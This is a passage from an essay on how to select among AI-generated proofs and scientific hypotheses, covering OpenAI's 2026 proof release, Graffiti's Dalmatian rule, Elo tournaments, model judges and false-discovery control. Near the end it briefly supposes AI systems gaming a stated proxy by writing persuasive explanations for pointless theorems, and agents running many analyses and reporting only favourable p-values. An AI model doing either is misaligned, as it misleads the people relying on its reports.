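The approximate number of problems is more information than OpenAI gave in August, but it isn't enough to calculate a success rate. If each family settled one problem, the model would have solved about 9% of the 4,000. The true share is higher if OpenAI left out correct results it considered minor, and lower if some published proofs are wrong. The three-hour average also covers only the published results. If every failed attempt also took three hours, the total would be about 32 hours per family.

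Precision depends on what happened to the remaining problems. Suppose the model declined most of them and offered proofs for only 400, nearly all correct, leaving OpenAI little to filter out. Now suppose it offered proofs for 3,000, most of them wrong, and OpenAI removed the wrong ones its checks detected. OpenAI could have published the same number of manuscripts in either case, but many more wrong proofs would probably have slipped through in the second. Readers would need to know how many proofs the model offered, how many OpenAI rejected, and what fraction of a sample of the rejected proofs was correct.

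Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a formal proof. If each family has one main result, about 216 did not. Even if 95% of those were correct, about 11 would be wrong, and a reader could not tell which ones from the results themselves.

Corrections began immediately. Techno-Science reports that on 7 October OpenAI removed three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised 14 others, some to repair arguments and some to clarify conditions, which left 719 manuscripts. In late November, Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* counted 706 results in the release. The difference may reflect further withdrawals or a different counting method.

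The 17 manuscripts changed on the first day make up 2.4% of the release. This figure is a poor guide to the eventual error rate, since few people could have read more than a handful of the papers by then. Few corrections can mean that the proofs are good or that nobody has checked them. One error invalidated three manuscripts, presumably because they relied on the same argument, so counting papers also overstates the number of separate results.

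### Objections to the release, and OpenAI's reasons

In September, after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, Tao had objected in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Claims 'Internal AI Model' Just Cracked A $1 Million Math Mystery* that AI companies rarely disclose the approaches that didn't work. As in the earlier forum discussion, he is concerned with what mathematicians learn from failed attempts, but the same information would help them judge a selector. A list of unsuccessful approaches would also save others from repeating them.

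Another objection is that there is too much to read. At one week per manuscript, one person would need about 14 years to check the whole release, and some papers may take much longer than a week. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems. He found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. The article adds that GPT-5.6 Sol dismissed one of the best-known results as a hallucination, but a weaker model's judgment of a research proof is poor evidence either way.

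The Association for Human Mathematics, a professional body with about 750 members, called the release of over 700 files at once a demonstration of power rather than scholarship. The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’* reports that the association urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. The association's members already pledge not to work with commercial AI companies, so a better-organised release would probably not have satisfied them.

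Critics also dislike the mixture of checked and unchecked results. OpenAI warns in its notes that some of the results without formal proofs could have problems. A reader who hears that the release includes Lean proofs may trust all of it. Even the formal proofs may differ from the written ones, as happened with Navier–Stokes. OpenAI says it will fix errors quickly, record each correction as a new version, keep the old versions public and add more formal proofs.

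OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. Andrew Sutherland of MIT doubts this account and would treat such claims as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can repeat the work, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. Mathematicians can check a proof without knowing where it came from, but they have only OpenAI's word for the success rate and the cost.

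OpenAI said it wanted to enable further progress in mathematics, and it plans to fund workshops and conferences to study the results. It also had reason to expect criticism if it waited. In September it had announced that the model had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems, without naming them, and mathematicians had complained that they couldn't check the claim without proofs. Formalising every result first would have delayed the release of the correct ones. However, OpenAI could have released the formalised results first and added the others as it checked them, which would have addressed most of the complaint about mixing the two.

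### The advisory group's recommendations

OpenAI announced an independent advisory group on 21 September, after 25 winners of the Fields Medal criticised the conduct of AI companies. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence is based at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Its members include Martin Hairer, one of the medallists who signed the criticism. NPR reports that OpenAI ruled out from the start any advice from the group on how fast to pursue new results.

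ČT24's *AI vyřešila stovky matematických problémů, tvrdí OpenAI. Vědci protestují* quotes a statement of 29 September in which the group begins by saying it does not endorse companies testing closed models on hard mathematical problems. The reason, according to the Indian Express, is that companies with private models could get ahead of everyone else and create a two-tier field.

For companies that go ahead regardless, the group recommended ways of publishing the results. OpenAI followed some of them in October.

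| Recommendation | What OpenAI did in October |
|---|---|
| Publish promptly through academic channels | Published on GitHub and said it was exploring community-run alternatives |
| Identify the model | Described it only as an internal frontier model |
| Publish the prompts | Did not publish them |
| Report the computation used | Gave an average, but no figures for individual problems |
| Publish the model's reasoning | Published summaries for 10 of the 372 families |
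| Formalise proofs where possible | Formalised about 42% of the main results |

The group also asked companies not to turn results into marketing, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI says it drew on the group's advice and will improve citations and exposition in future releases.

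The group says its involvement does not validate the October results and that publication is only a first step towards understanding them, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*. Engadget, however, described the results as confirmed by the group.

Publishing prompts and computing costs would let others repeat the attempts and count the failures once they had access to the model. To measure how many correct proofs OpenAI's selection had discarded, they would also need the rejected manuscripts and enough mathematicians willing to read proofs that someone had already judged wrong.

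### The Yang–Mills and Riemann claims

OpenAI handled one later result very differently, by withholding the proof. On 26 October, it announced solutions to three more famous problems and released the model's output for two of them, the Kakeya conjecture and the exponential time hypothesis. The withheld proof is 1,147 pages long and concerns Yang–Mills theory, a framework that underlies much of particle physics. OpenAI says it shows that the theory exists in a strict mathematical sense. A committee of five physicists is deciding what to do with the proof and wants to be convinced that it is correct before releasing it.

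Hindustan Times reports that mathematicians at a meeting in London criticised such secrecy because it makes needless errors more likely and could create an illusion of progress. The committee does spare others from reading a very long proof that may be wrong. But OpenAI announced the result before the committee had finished, which left outsiders with a claim they could neither use nor refute. It could have waited for the committee's decision.

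The Riemann hypothesis is that all the zeros of the zeta function, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. The claim to have proved it came with much stronger evidence. On 20 November, Anthropic's Levent Alpöge, who had worked on the problem with Claude, released 17 million lines of Lean code. In his announcement, reproduced in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says the formal proof uses no unproved assumptions and the method extends to a more general form of the hypothesis.

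The next day, according to Understanding AI, a group of independent mathematicians reported that they had run the code through several Lean proof checkers and found every step valid. The newsletter concludes that the proof could be wrong only if all the checkers had undetected bugs. The formal statement also has to match the hypothesis, but a mismatch is a smaller risk here than with Navier–Stokes. Once the zeta function is defined, the hypothesis takes a line or two to state, and thousands of mathematicians know what it should say.

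Knowing how many other problems Alpöge and Claude attempted would help someone estimate the chance that the next famous problem will be solved, or decide how far to trust an argument from the same system that nobody had formalised. It isn't needed to decide whether this proof is correct.

As of late November, the code had passed its checks, but mathematicians had only begun to look for the ideas in it. Alpöge expects others to simplify the argument greatly. Alessandro Maria Masullo has also drafted a proof of over 900 pages without AI. Thezvi reports that Masullo himself says it is far from ready.

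## Criteria for whether a correct result matters

In a February 2026 essay, the Toronto mathematician Daniel Litt imagined a library in which superintelligent AI systems have written down every possible proof. A visiting mathematician could read any proof but could never prove anything new. According to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, Litt thinks mathematicians would be thrilled. He says his own job wouldn't change, because his job is to understand things.

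Every proof in the library is correct, so a selector that tests only for correctness would accept them all. In principle, a short program could already write such a library by generating every possible text in order of length and keeping the ones that Lean accepts as proofs. It would eventually write every formal proof, but a reader would have to get past endless facts like 4,817 + 2 = 4,819 to find one worth reading. Live Science's *An Anthropic mathematician claims to have proven the Riemann hypothesis* uses the term "mathematical judgment" for the ability to tell a correct but boring result from one that changes how people think about a problem or a whole area.

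Real collections of AI proofs are still far from Litt's library. He notes that the models attempting First Proof also wrote thousands of pages of garbage. But as machines check more of the proofs, correctness will do less to narrow the choice. Correctness was already too weak a criterion in the Erdős study, where most of the correct responses did not answer the intended question.

### AM's rules for interesting concepts

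In the late 1950s, Hao Wang's Program II produced a large number of formulas in logic, but it was difficult to find the interesting ones, according to *Automated conjecturing with TxGraffiti* (Davila, 2024).

Douglas Lenat's 1970s program AM was an early attempt to express a criterion for interesting mathematics as rules. It started with about a hundred basic concepts, such as sets and equality, and roughly 250 rules of thumb. AM used the rules to propose tasks, such as finding examples of a concept or generalising it, and to give each task reasons with numerical ratings. It worked on the task with the highest overall rating, and its findings changed the ratings of other concepts and tasks.

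One of AM's rules was that if a function is interesting, the inputs that give extreme outputs are worth studying. AM applied this to the function that lists a number's divisors. The numbers with exactly two divisors are the primes, and those with exactly three, such as 4, 9 and 25, all turned out to be squares of primes. An unexpected connection like this raised the ratings of the concepts involved, so AM spent more time on primes. It then conjectured that every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in only one way, and that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Mathematicians had proved the first long before, and the second is Goldbach's conjecture, from 1742.

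AM picked out some concepts that mathematicians also value, but it added little to mathematics. In 1984, Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna objected that Lenat's published description didn't match the program, which made it hard to know how much the general rules had contributed. The same year, Lenat and John Seely Brown attributed part of AM's success to the language it was written in, Lisp, because a small change to a short Lisp program often gives another meaningful piece of elementary mathematics.

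### Graffiti's Dalmatian rule

Siemion Fajtlowicz's program Graffiti, which *Adaptive Monte Carlo Search for Conjecture Refutation in Graph Theory* (2023) dates to 1984, looked for inequalities between numerical properties of graphs, such as I ≤ J or I ≤ J + K, and tested them on a stored collection of graphs. Far too many passed, so Fajtlowicz used the *Dalmatian rule*, which keeps a new bound only if it holds on every stored graph and, for at least one of those graphs, is sharper than every bound already kept.

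Suppose the collection contains three graphs: a triangle, a square, and a star with one central point linked to three others. The goal is to find upper bounds on the size of the largest independent set, the largest group of points with no links among them. A point's degree is its number of links. The program considers five candidate bounds in this order:

| Candidate bound | Triangle | Star | Square | Decision |
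|---|---|---|---|---|
| *True size of the largest set* | *1* | *3* | *2* | |
| Number of points minus 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | Keep, since the list is empty |
| Number of links | 3 | 3 | 4 | Reject: never sharper than the first bound |
| Largest degree | 2 | 3 | 2 | Keep: sharper on the square |
| Number of points minus largest degree | 1 | 1 | 2 | Reject: false for the star |
| Number of points minus smallest degree | 1 | 3 | 2 | Keep: sharper on the triangle |

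When the program keeps the largest-degree bound, the first bound becomes redundant because it is no longer sharper for any of the graphs, so the program moves it to a separate store. The last bound then makes the largest-degree bound redundant too. Since the last bound is exact for all three graphs, no other bound can improve on it, and the program will reject every other bound until someone adds a graph.

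The last bound is a theorem because any point in an independent set has at least as many neighbours as the smallest degree, and all of them lie outside the set. The largest-degree bound is false in general. In a path of five points, the first, third and fifth form an independent set of three, but the largest degree is two. If someone had added this path before the program reached the last candidate, the program would have had to drop the largest-degree bound and bring back the first one. *The Optimist* (2024) quotes Fajtlowicz's explanation that Graffiti stored its less informative conjectures for this reason.

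*Advancements in Research Mathematics through AI* (2023) gives a stricter version of the rule, in which a new bound must be exact on a graph where no earlier bound was. The two versions agree in this example, but if the true value were 3 and a new bound improved the best estimate from 5 to 4, the bound would satisfy only the looser version. Under the stricter version, the program can never keep more bounds than it has graphs.

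Graffiti's conjectures led to substantial work in graph theory and mathematical chemistry. In 1988, for example, Fan Chung proved the conjecture that the average distance between points in a connected graph is at most the size of its largest independent set. Davila's program, TxGraffiti, uses similar filters and ranks bounds by how many stored graphs they are exact on. One of its conjectures was that if every point in a graph has the same number of links, the largest independent set is no bigger than the largest set of links that share no points.

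A bound that survives the rule may still be false for a graph nobody has stored, and Davila notes that the search has no natural stopping point unless someone sets a goal or a time limit. The rule also measures only whether a bound adds information to a particular list, so it would accept a contrived formula that is slightly sharper on one obscure graph and reject a beautiful restatement of a known bound. Much of Graffiti's relevance came from the people who chose which properties it should bound. *The Optimist* describes Graffiti as most useful for properties that mathematicians were already studying and that existing theory predicted poorly.

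### Epoch AI's notability tiers

Epoch AI has a more ambitious criterion for the unsolved problems in FrontierMath: Open Problems. Litt, Bloom and Dan Romik make up its editorial board, and each accepted problem goes into one of four tiers.

| Tier | Definition | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Moderately Interesting | At least 10 years old, and at least two independent teams have worked on it. It has connections to broader questions but is not a priority for any large research programme. | The age and the number of teams, from publications |
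| Solid Result | A strong researcher in the area would be happy if their median output were of this calibre, but it would get little attention outside its subfield. | Little, except by asking researchers |
| Major Advance | The median person in a broad area, such as number theory, would take note and probably make time to understand the outline of the solution. | How people in the area respond to a solution |
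| Breakthrough | The median mathematician would want to know about it, and it could be one of the year's best results in all of mathematics. | How mathematicians in general respond to a solution |

Only the lowest tier includes facts that a third party could look up, and even those are imperfect evidence. Teams that fail often publish nothing, so the literature may show one attempt when there were five. A problem can also be old because few people care about it, which is presumably why the definition requires two teams as well as ten years.

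The upper tiers are opinions about how mathematicians would react, but they are specific enough to test. A year after someone solved a "Major Advance" in number theory, a researcher could ask a random sample of number theorists whether they had tried to understand the solution. Publicity would make the results harder to interpret, since mathematicians might read a proof mainly because an AI system wrote it.

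When Epoch AI is unsure which tier a problem belongs in, it chooses the lower one, because it would rather discover unexpected interest in a solution than downgrade a problem after someone solves it. The tiers are assigned before anyone has seen a solution, so they can't reflect what people learn from a particular one. A new technique and a lucky computer search would get the same rating if they solved the same problem. However, Epoch AI plans to say so when an AI system breaks a record through a simple improvement that people had overlooked.

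### Learning to predict what people will value

A developer could instead train a model on examples of what people have valued, such as pairs of papers labeled by which one experts preferred or which one gathered more citations. The model would then score new results, as a reward model scores answers.

Citations measure attention, which also depends on how many people work in a field and how famous the authors are. A model might pick the more-cited paper in most pairs by detecting fashionable topics, much as the rule about triangles and hyphens picked out correct proofs without checking any mathematics. Comparing papers only within the same field and year would remove some of these shortcuts. Training the model on papers from one period and testing it on papers from a much later one would help show whether it had learned anything that still applies after fashions change.

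Even then, the labels may take too long to arrive. In *Terence Tao*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel gives the example of Copernicus, whose model of circular orbits around the sun was less accurate than Ptolemy's Earth-centred one. A predictor that learned from short-term success would probably have chosen Ptolemy's. Patel says that such theories survive through judgement and heuristics that nobody can yet put into words, let alone turn into a training signal.

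### Value that appears only later

Many mathematicians doubt that any score assigned when a result is selected could capture its value. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) argues that the main purpose of mathematics is to find significant truths and understand how they connect, rather than to prove theorems. Proofs serve to validate the discoveries.

*Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026) starts with the simple goal of solving as many open problems as possible and revises it step by step. Pursuing that goal alone produces many wrong solutions, so someone must also verify them. People may not understand a verified proof, so its authors must explain it clearly. Other mathematicians then have to digest the result and build it into their own work. Finally, the field has to restate the result in its natural generality, find the right proof rather than the first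 one, and put it in textbooks. Tao considers this last stage the slowest and the most valuable.

Digesting a result and writing it into textbooks happen after selection and depend on other people. Two proofs of an important theorem could be correct and equally clear, but one could contain a technique that will help solve a dozen other problems while the other is a calculation that has no further use. Experts might guess which is which, but they might not know until people have spent years working with both.

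Optimising for clarity can make a proof harder to learn from. In human writing, an unusually careful lemma or an apologetic remark often shows where the author struggled and where a reader should slow down. Tao worries that AI polishing removes these signs, so that routine and difficult steps look equally easy. As a young man he was frustrated by Jean Bourgain's papers, but struggling through them taught him how Bourgain thought.

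Counting solved problems used to measure progress fairly well, because solving a hard problem usually meant developing techniques and training students along the way. In *Math 2.0*, the slides for an October lecture at Caltech, Tao (2026) says this proxy was largely accurate while proofs were scarce but has become misaligned with progress now that they are abundant. The Indian Express reports that he compared open problems to lighthouses, which guide exploration but are not its destination. If failed attempts can be worth more than the final solution, as he argues, a selector that evaluates only finished proofs will miss some of the most valuable mathematics.

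People may also value different things in the same result. In Quanta Magazine's *What Makes for 'Good' Mathematics?*, Tao recalls learning as a student that some mathematicians care most about applications and others about beauty, difficulty or technique. Anyone combining these into a single score would have to decide how much each should count. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) expect that society will still need mathematicians to formulate and prioritise questions, even if AI does most of the proving. They concede that AI may eventually become better at those tasks too.

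### Why state a criterion that is incomplete?

Nobody can study hundreds of manuscripts at once, so someone still has to decide what to read first, and that decision can't wait decades until it's clear which ones mattered. If the people who choose state their proxy for value, others can audit it. For example, anyone can rerun the Dalmatian rule and find the graph that refutes a bound, or check whether a problem is really ten years old. OpenAI chose its 722 manuscripts partly for their significance, but it published no standard, so outsiders can't tell whether it applied one consistently.

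Some mathematicians think proofs have received too much credit and propose rewarding other things. In *If math is more than proof, we need to better celebrate the rest of it*, Sanderson (2026) asks which proxies should replace proofs. He suggests defining a "motivated explanation" more firmly and giving good new ones the kind of academic credit that proofs of open problems have received. According to news.at's *Mathematik und KI*, the number theorist Frank Calegari wants to require authors to explain why a result is interesting and how it connects to the field.

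Tao's rule of thumb is that authors shouldn't publish a result, even one with a computer-verified proof, unless they can show that they could give a clear, correct, expert-level talk on it. Other experts could test this by listening and asking questions. He would also accept AI filters that flag papers with poor verification, missing attribution or incoherent exposition, but he doesn't think they can replace human referees.

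However, stating a proxy makes it easier to exploit. Tao cites Goodhart's law, which says that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. If journals rewarded motivated explanations, AI systems could learn to write persuasive ones for pointless theorems. An audit can show that someone applied a rule correctly without showing that the rule identifies anything valuable.

Unstated taste can also be tested to some extent. Several experts could rank the same anonymous results independently, and researchers could compare the rankings with one another and with what mathematicians were using ten years later. That could identify experts whose judgement deserves trust, but it wouldn't explain their choices. If the Dalmatian rule keeps a useless bound, people can see which condition let it through and change that condition, whereas if an expert judges badly, they may only be able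 to choose a different expert.

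## Selecting scientific hypotheses

A proof contains everything a reader needs to check it, but a scientific hypothesis has to be tested by measurement. To find out whether a gut bacterium breaks down a drug, for example, someone has to put the two together and measure what happens. In *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, DeBardeleben (2026) makes the same point about AI systems, which can't use a measurement that nobody has made, however well they reason.

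AI systems can write thousands of hypotheses in the time a laboratory takes to test one. A quick selector, such as a model judge, therefore determines only which hypotheses get a laboratory test. A good selector raises the share of true hypotheses among those tested, but the test is still needed to show which ones are true.

### Criteria that conflict

Selectors of hypotheses usually apply some mixture of five criteria:

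- novelty (nobody has proposed it before)
- plausibility (it is likely to be true, given what people already know)
- feasibility (a laboratory can test it with the time and money available)
- expected information (the test is likely to settle something uncertain)
- importance (a lot would change if it were true)

Suppose doctors want to know why some patients stop responding to a liver drug, and an AI system generates three explanations, more than one of which could be true.

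| Hypothesis | Chance it is true | Cost of a decisive test | Expected information | If it is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some patients skip doses | 95% | $5,000 | 0.29 bits | Doctors already know about this problem |
| Liver cells make less of the protein the drug acts on | 40% | $40,000 | 0.97 bits | Doctors could predict who will respond |
| Gut bacteria break the drug down | 10% | $200,000 | 0.47 bits | Doctors could rescue this drug and perhaps others |

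The first hypothesis ranks highest on plausibility and feasibility, and the third ranks highest on novelty and importance. The second ranks highest on expected information, because its test has the least predictable result. A decisive test of a hypothesis with probability p gives an average of −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits, where one bit is the information in a fair coin toss. Dividing expected information by the cost of the test ranks the first hypothesis highest again.

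Expected information has long been a criterion for selection. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes Adam, a robot that studied yeast genes in the 2000s. Adam held competing hypotheses in a logical language, chose experiments that would distinguish between them, ran the experiments and revised each hypothesis's probability. If exactly one of eight equally likely hypotheses is true, testing one of them alone gives an expected 0.54 bits of information. An experiment gives a full bit if four of the hypotheses predict one result and the other four predict another. Three experiments that each halve the remaining hypotheses are enough to find the true one. This method can find the true hypothesis only if it is among the candidates.

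Novelty and feasibility also conflict in the hypotheses that models write. DeBardeleben cites experiments by O'Neill, Ghosal and colleagues in which a model judge rated hypotheses from fine-tuned models as more feasible but less novel than those from models that were only prompted.

### The AI co-scientist's tournament

The best-known selector of hypotheses is part of Google's AI co-scientist, a group of agents built on the Gemini 2.0 model. Google introduced the system in February 2025, and *Nature* published the work on 19 May 2026, according to Nature Asia (2026). The process goes as follows:

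1. A scientist describes a research goal. One agent searches the literature and writes hypotheses.
2. A second agent reviews them. A quick first review discards hypotheses that are clearly wrong or already known. Longer reviews search the literature, or split a hypothesis into its assumptions and check each one.
3. The remaining hypotheses enter a tournament, each with a rating of 1,200. A ranking agent pairs them up, favouring pairs that resemble each other and hypotheses that are new or highly rated.
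4. The ranking agent decides which hypothesis in each pair is better. It simulates a debate of several turns between top-rated hypotheses and makes a single quick comparison for the rest. The winner then takes rating points from the loser.
5. Another agent writes new hypotheses by combining, simplifying or repairing the top-rated ones. The originals stay in the tournament, and the new ones must compete against them.
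6. A final agent summarises the criticisms that keep coming up and adds them to the other agents' instructions for the next round.

The ratings use the Elo system from chess. If hypotheses A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the system expects A to win with probability

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

After the match, A's rating changes by K(S − E), where S is 1 if A wins and 0 if it loses, and E is A's expected score. B's rating changes by the same amount in the other direction. The constant K limits how far one result can move a rating, and 32 is a common value in chess. If A has 1,200 points and B has 1,300, then E is 0.36. If A wins, it gains 32 × 0.64, or about 20 points, which raises it to 1,220 and lowers B to 1,280. If B wins, as expected, B gains only about 12 points and A loses the same number.

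An Elo rating only compares a hypothesis with others in the same pool, so one hypothesis will rank first even if all of them are false. ASCollab, a network of AI agents that look for patterns in cancer data, has a similar limitation. According to *Hypothesis Hunting with Evolving Networks of Autonomous Scientific Agents* (Liu, Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues, 2025), its agents score one another's findings for support, soundness, significance and originality, and another agent then compares related findings. The network accepts a fixed share of the findings, so it accepts as many from a bad round as from a good one of the same size.

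### Do the ratings track quality?

Google tested the Elo ratings on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions with known answers. Answers with higher ratings were more often correct, and the top-rated answer to each question was correct 78.4% of the time. Google also reported that the ratings of the best hypotheses kept rising as the system used more computation on a research goal. In a small comparison covering 11 research goals, experts preferred the system's output to other models' output and gave it an average of 3.64 out of 5 for novelty and 3.09 for impact.

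The GPQA result is the most informative because the correct answers came from outside the system. However, a model may have partly memorized the answers to GPQA questions, while a new hypothesis has no settled answer. The rising ratings are much weaker evidence because the same judge that guided the search also assigned the ratings.

The main objection to tournaments is that they can only amplify the judge's existing preferences. Suppose a judge picks the better of two hypotheses 60% of the time and its mistakes are random. If the same pair met 100 times, the better one would win most of the matches about 97% of the time, so repeated matches would compensate for the judge's mistakes. Now suppose the mistakes come from a preference for familiar ideas. The familiar hypothesis would keep winning, and extra matches would only measure that preference more precisely. Rewriting the winners makes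 this worse, because the new hypotheses resemble the ones the judge already overrates.

*ResearchBench* (2025), a benchmark that includes a test of ranking hypotheses, found that many models largely preferred whichever hypothesis came first in the prompt. A tournament can cancel out this bias by comparing each pair of hypotheses in both orders. Reversing the order doesn't remove a preference for familiar ideas or confident writing, because that preference favors the same hypothesis in either position.

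There is good reason to expect the co-scientist's tournament to beat a single opinion from the same model, though it's unclear by how much. Literature searches can turn up a fact that refutes a hypothesis, and a debate can draw attention to a flaw that the judge would otherwise miss. The searches would do little, however, for an idea that nobody has written about. In the system's laboratory studies, experts also chose which proposals to test, so a mistaken rating did not lead directly to an experiment.

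### Model judges and working scientists

The largest comparison of model judges with scientists found little agreement between them. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) started from 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. A model extracted the puzzle each paper addressed and its background, leaving out the paper's own hypotheses. From this material, 26 AI systems proposed their own hypotheses. The researchers then sent each paper's authors five of these, chosen to differ from one another. In all, 6,749 scientists returned 25,139 sets of ratings covering novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and willingness to adopt the idea.

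Three models rated hypotheses using the same instructions and scale. No model's ratings had a correlation above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings on any criterion. A correlation of 0.35 accounts for only about 12% of the variation in the scientists' ratings. The models agreed most with the scientists on whether a hypothesis was true.

Part of the problem was that the models scored almost everything slightly above the middle of the 1-to-9 scale. Encouraging them to use extreme scores increased the standard deviation of the ratings by only 0.33 points. Describing the scientist's own ideas to the model, so that it could answer as that scientist would, helped slightly in most cases, but sometimes worsened judgements of novelty by OpenAI's o4-mini Deep Research, which searches the web.

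The researchers also tested a wider range of methods on 5,000 pairs of hypotheses, checking whether each method gave the higher score to the hypothesis the scientist had rated higher. All the methods were close to chance on novelty. Deep Research picked the more novel hypothesis 43% of the time, the more probable one 55% and the more feasible one 41%. Each method scored the two hypotheses separately, so the results don't show whether a model would do better by comparing them directly, as in a tournament.

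Training on the scientists' ratings helped more than any prompt. A 14-billion-parameter model trained on biologists' preferences picked the more novel hypothesis in 69% of pairs, the more probable in 67% and the more feasible in 62%. For comparison, the researchers found that two conference peer reviewers agreed on which of two papers was better 61% of the time. The two tasks are different, so this doesn't mean the model judges better than a reviewer.

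These ratings are opinions, and nobody tested the hypotheses. The scientists knew the subject well, since the questions came from their own papers, but they were not neutral. They rated hypotheses that resembled their own as less novel but more probable, and were more willing to adopt them. A model trained on their ratings could learn the same preference. The three prompted judges, which also included Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1, are much weaker than the strongest models of late 2026, and newer models might agree with scientists more often.

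The study also found that scientists seldom propose that one thing has no effect on another, and that every AI system in the study proposed this even less often. When the true answer is "no effect", it may therefore be missing from the pool.

### Ranking by the model's confidence

A selector can also use the probabilities a language model assigns to hypotheses instead of asking the model to judge them. Rajwal, Das and Ghosal (2026), in *Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They See One?*, gave models a paper's background and research question, followed by a possible hypothesis. They computed the probability the model assigned to the hypothesis's words, averaged over its length, and ranked the most probable hypothesis first. They also tried a second score based on the raw numbers the model computes before converting them into probabilities.

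The hypotheses came from *ResearchBench*, which covers 1,323 papers in 12 disciplines. Each paper's 16 candidates are its actual hypothesis and 15 alternatives developed from ideas that did not inspire the paper. Seven open models supplied the confidence scores. GPT-5 read all 16 candidates for a paper in one prompt and listed the five best.

| Selector | Paper's own hypothesis ranked first |
|---|---|
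| Random pick | 6.3% |
| GPT-5, prompted | 16.6% |
| Seven open models, probability score (average) | 33.1% |
| Seven open models, raw score (average) | 32.8% |
| Best single combination of model and score | 53.1% |

The confidence scores beat the prompted judge but were still wrong on two papers out of three. The best of the 14 combinations used Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model in the study, with the raw score. The researchers picked it after seeing the results, so its 53.1% is probably too optimistic. With the same raw score, Gemma 2 2B ranked the right hypothesis first for only 13.5% of papers. Someone choosing a model for a new set of hypotheses could not have known in advance which of the two models to use.

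Another figure in the study understates GPT-5's performance. The source paper's hypothesis ranked above an alternative in only 37.4% of head-to-head comparisons, less than the 50% expected from a random order. But GPT-5 listed only five candidates, and the scoring put the source paper's hypothesis last whenever GPT-5 left it off the list, which happened for 58.3% of papers. Placing it at random among the 11 unlisted candidates would have raised the figure to about 57%.

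It is also unclear what the confidence scores measure. Rajwal and colleagues point out that experts wrote the correct hypotheses, which may read better than the alternatives. The models may have seen some of the papers in training, although the two Llama models that did best finished training before the papers came out. The paper's hypothesis also may not be the only true one of the 16. The benchmark measures whether a selector can recognise what scientists chose to study. DeBardeleben, who cites the result, calls the performance "far from reliable".

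*ResearchBench* found that larger models ranked these hypotheses considerably better when comparing them in pairs. The smallest model did well with confidence scores, which suggests that the two methods rely on different signals, one of which may be style.

### Selecting with data

Selecting hypotheses by their test results also leads to mistakes. Suppose a system proposes 1,000 hypotheses and 50 of them are true. A test at the usual 5% significance level accepts 5% of false hypotheses, and a test with 80% power accepts 80% of true ones. Testing all 1,000 therefore accepts 40 true hypotheses and about 48 false ones, so a hypothesis with a significant result is more likely to be false than true.

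This calculation uses the precision formula again, with p = 0.05, t = 0.8 and f = 0.05. If an inexpensive model judge first narrowed the 1,000 hypotheses to 200 that included 30 of the true ones, the tests would accept 24 true and about 8 false hypotheses. Precision would rise from 46% to 74% with a fifth of the laboratory work, but the 20 true hypotheses that the judge discarded would never be tested.

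In 1995, the statisticians Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed a way to limit the share of false hypotheses among those accepted. The user chooses a limit, q, for the average of this share. The procedure uses each test's p-value, the chance of getting a result at least as extreme if the hypothesis were false. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last position k where the p-value is at or below qk/m, and accepts every hypothesis up to that point.

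Here are ten tests with q = 0.05:

| Position | p-value | Limit | Within limit? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.005 | Yes | Accept |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.010 | Yes | Accept |
| 3 | 0.017 | 0.015 | No | Accept |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.020 | Yes | Accept |
| 5 | 0.041 | 0.025 | No | Reject |
| 6 to 10 | 0.12 and above | 0.030 to 0.050 | No | Reject |

The third hypothesis exceeds its own limit but is accepted because the fourth is within its limit. The fifth is rejected, although it would have passed an ordinary 5% test. The limits are looser further down the list because one false acceptance matters less among 40 accepted hypotheses than among four.

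The stricter standard finds fewer true effects. If all 50 true effects in the larger example are equally strong and are tested with ordinary two-sided tests, the procedure with q = 0.05 accepts about 14 true hypotheses and usually at most one false one. With q = 0.2, it accepts about 27 true and 6 false. The looser limit would be attractive if follow-up experiments were cheap, and the stricter one would be better if the next step were an expensive clinical trial.

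The guarantee holds when the tests are independent, and under some forms of dependence. It also requires m to count every test. If an AI system ran 1,000 tests and reported only the 100 smallest p-values, a reader who set m to 100 would use limits ten times too high. The system's owner might not know the right number either, because an agent can try many analyses before it settles on one.

### POPPER's sequential tests

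Repeatedly testing a single hypothesis until one test succeeds also raises the risk of accepting a false one. With five independent tests at the 5% level, a false hypothesis has a 23% chance of passing at least one. *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (2025) introduces POPPER, a system of AI agents that can keep adding tests while controlling this error rate.

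One agent works out something specific that should be observable if the main hypothesis is true and designs an experiment to look for it. A second agent runs the experiment, usually by writing code to analyse an existing database, and returns a p-value. POPPER adds this to the evidence from earlier rounds, then either accepts the hypothesis or designs another experiment. If the evidence is still too weak after the maximum number of rounds, POPPER does not accept the hypothesis.

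To combine the rounds, POPPER converts each p-value into an *e-value*, a number that averages at most 1 when the hypothesis is false. One standard conversion is e = 1/(2√p), which turns a p-value of 0.01 into 5 and a p-value of 0.64 into 0.625. The system multiplies the e-values and accepts the hypothesis if the product reaches 1/α, where α is the error rate the user will tolerate.

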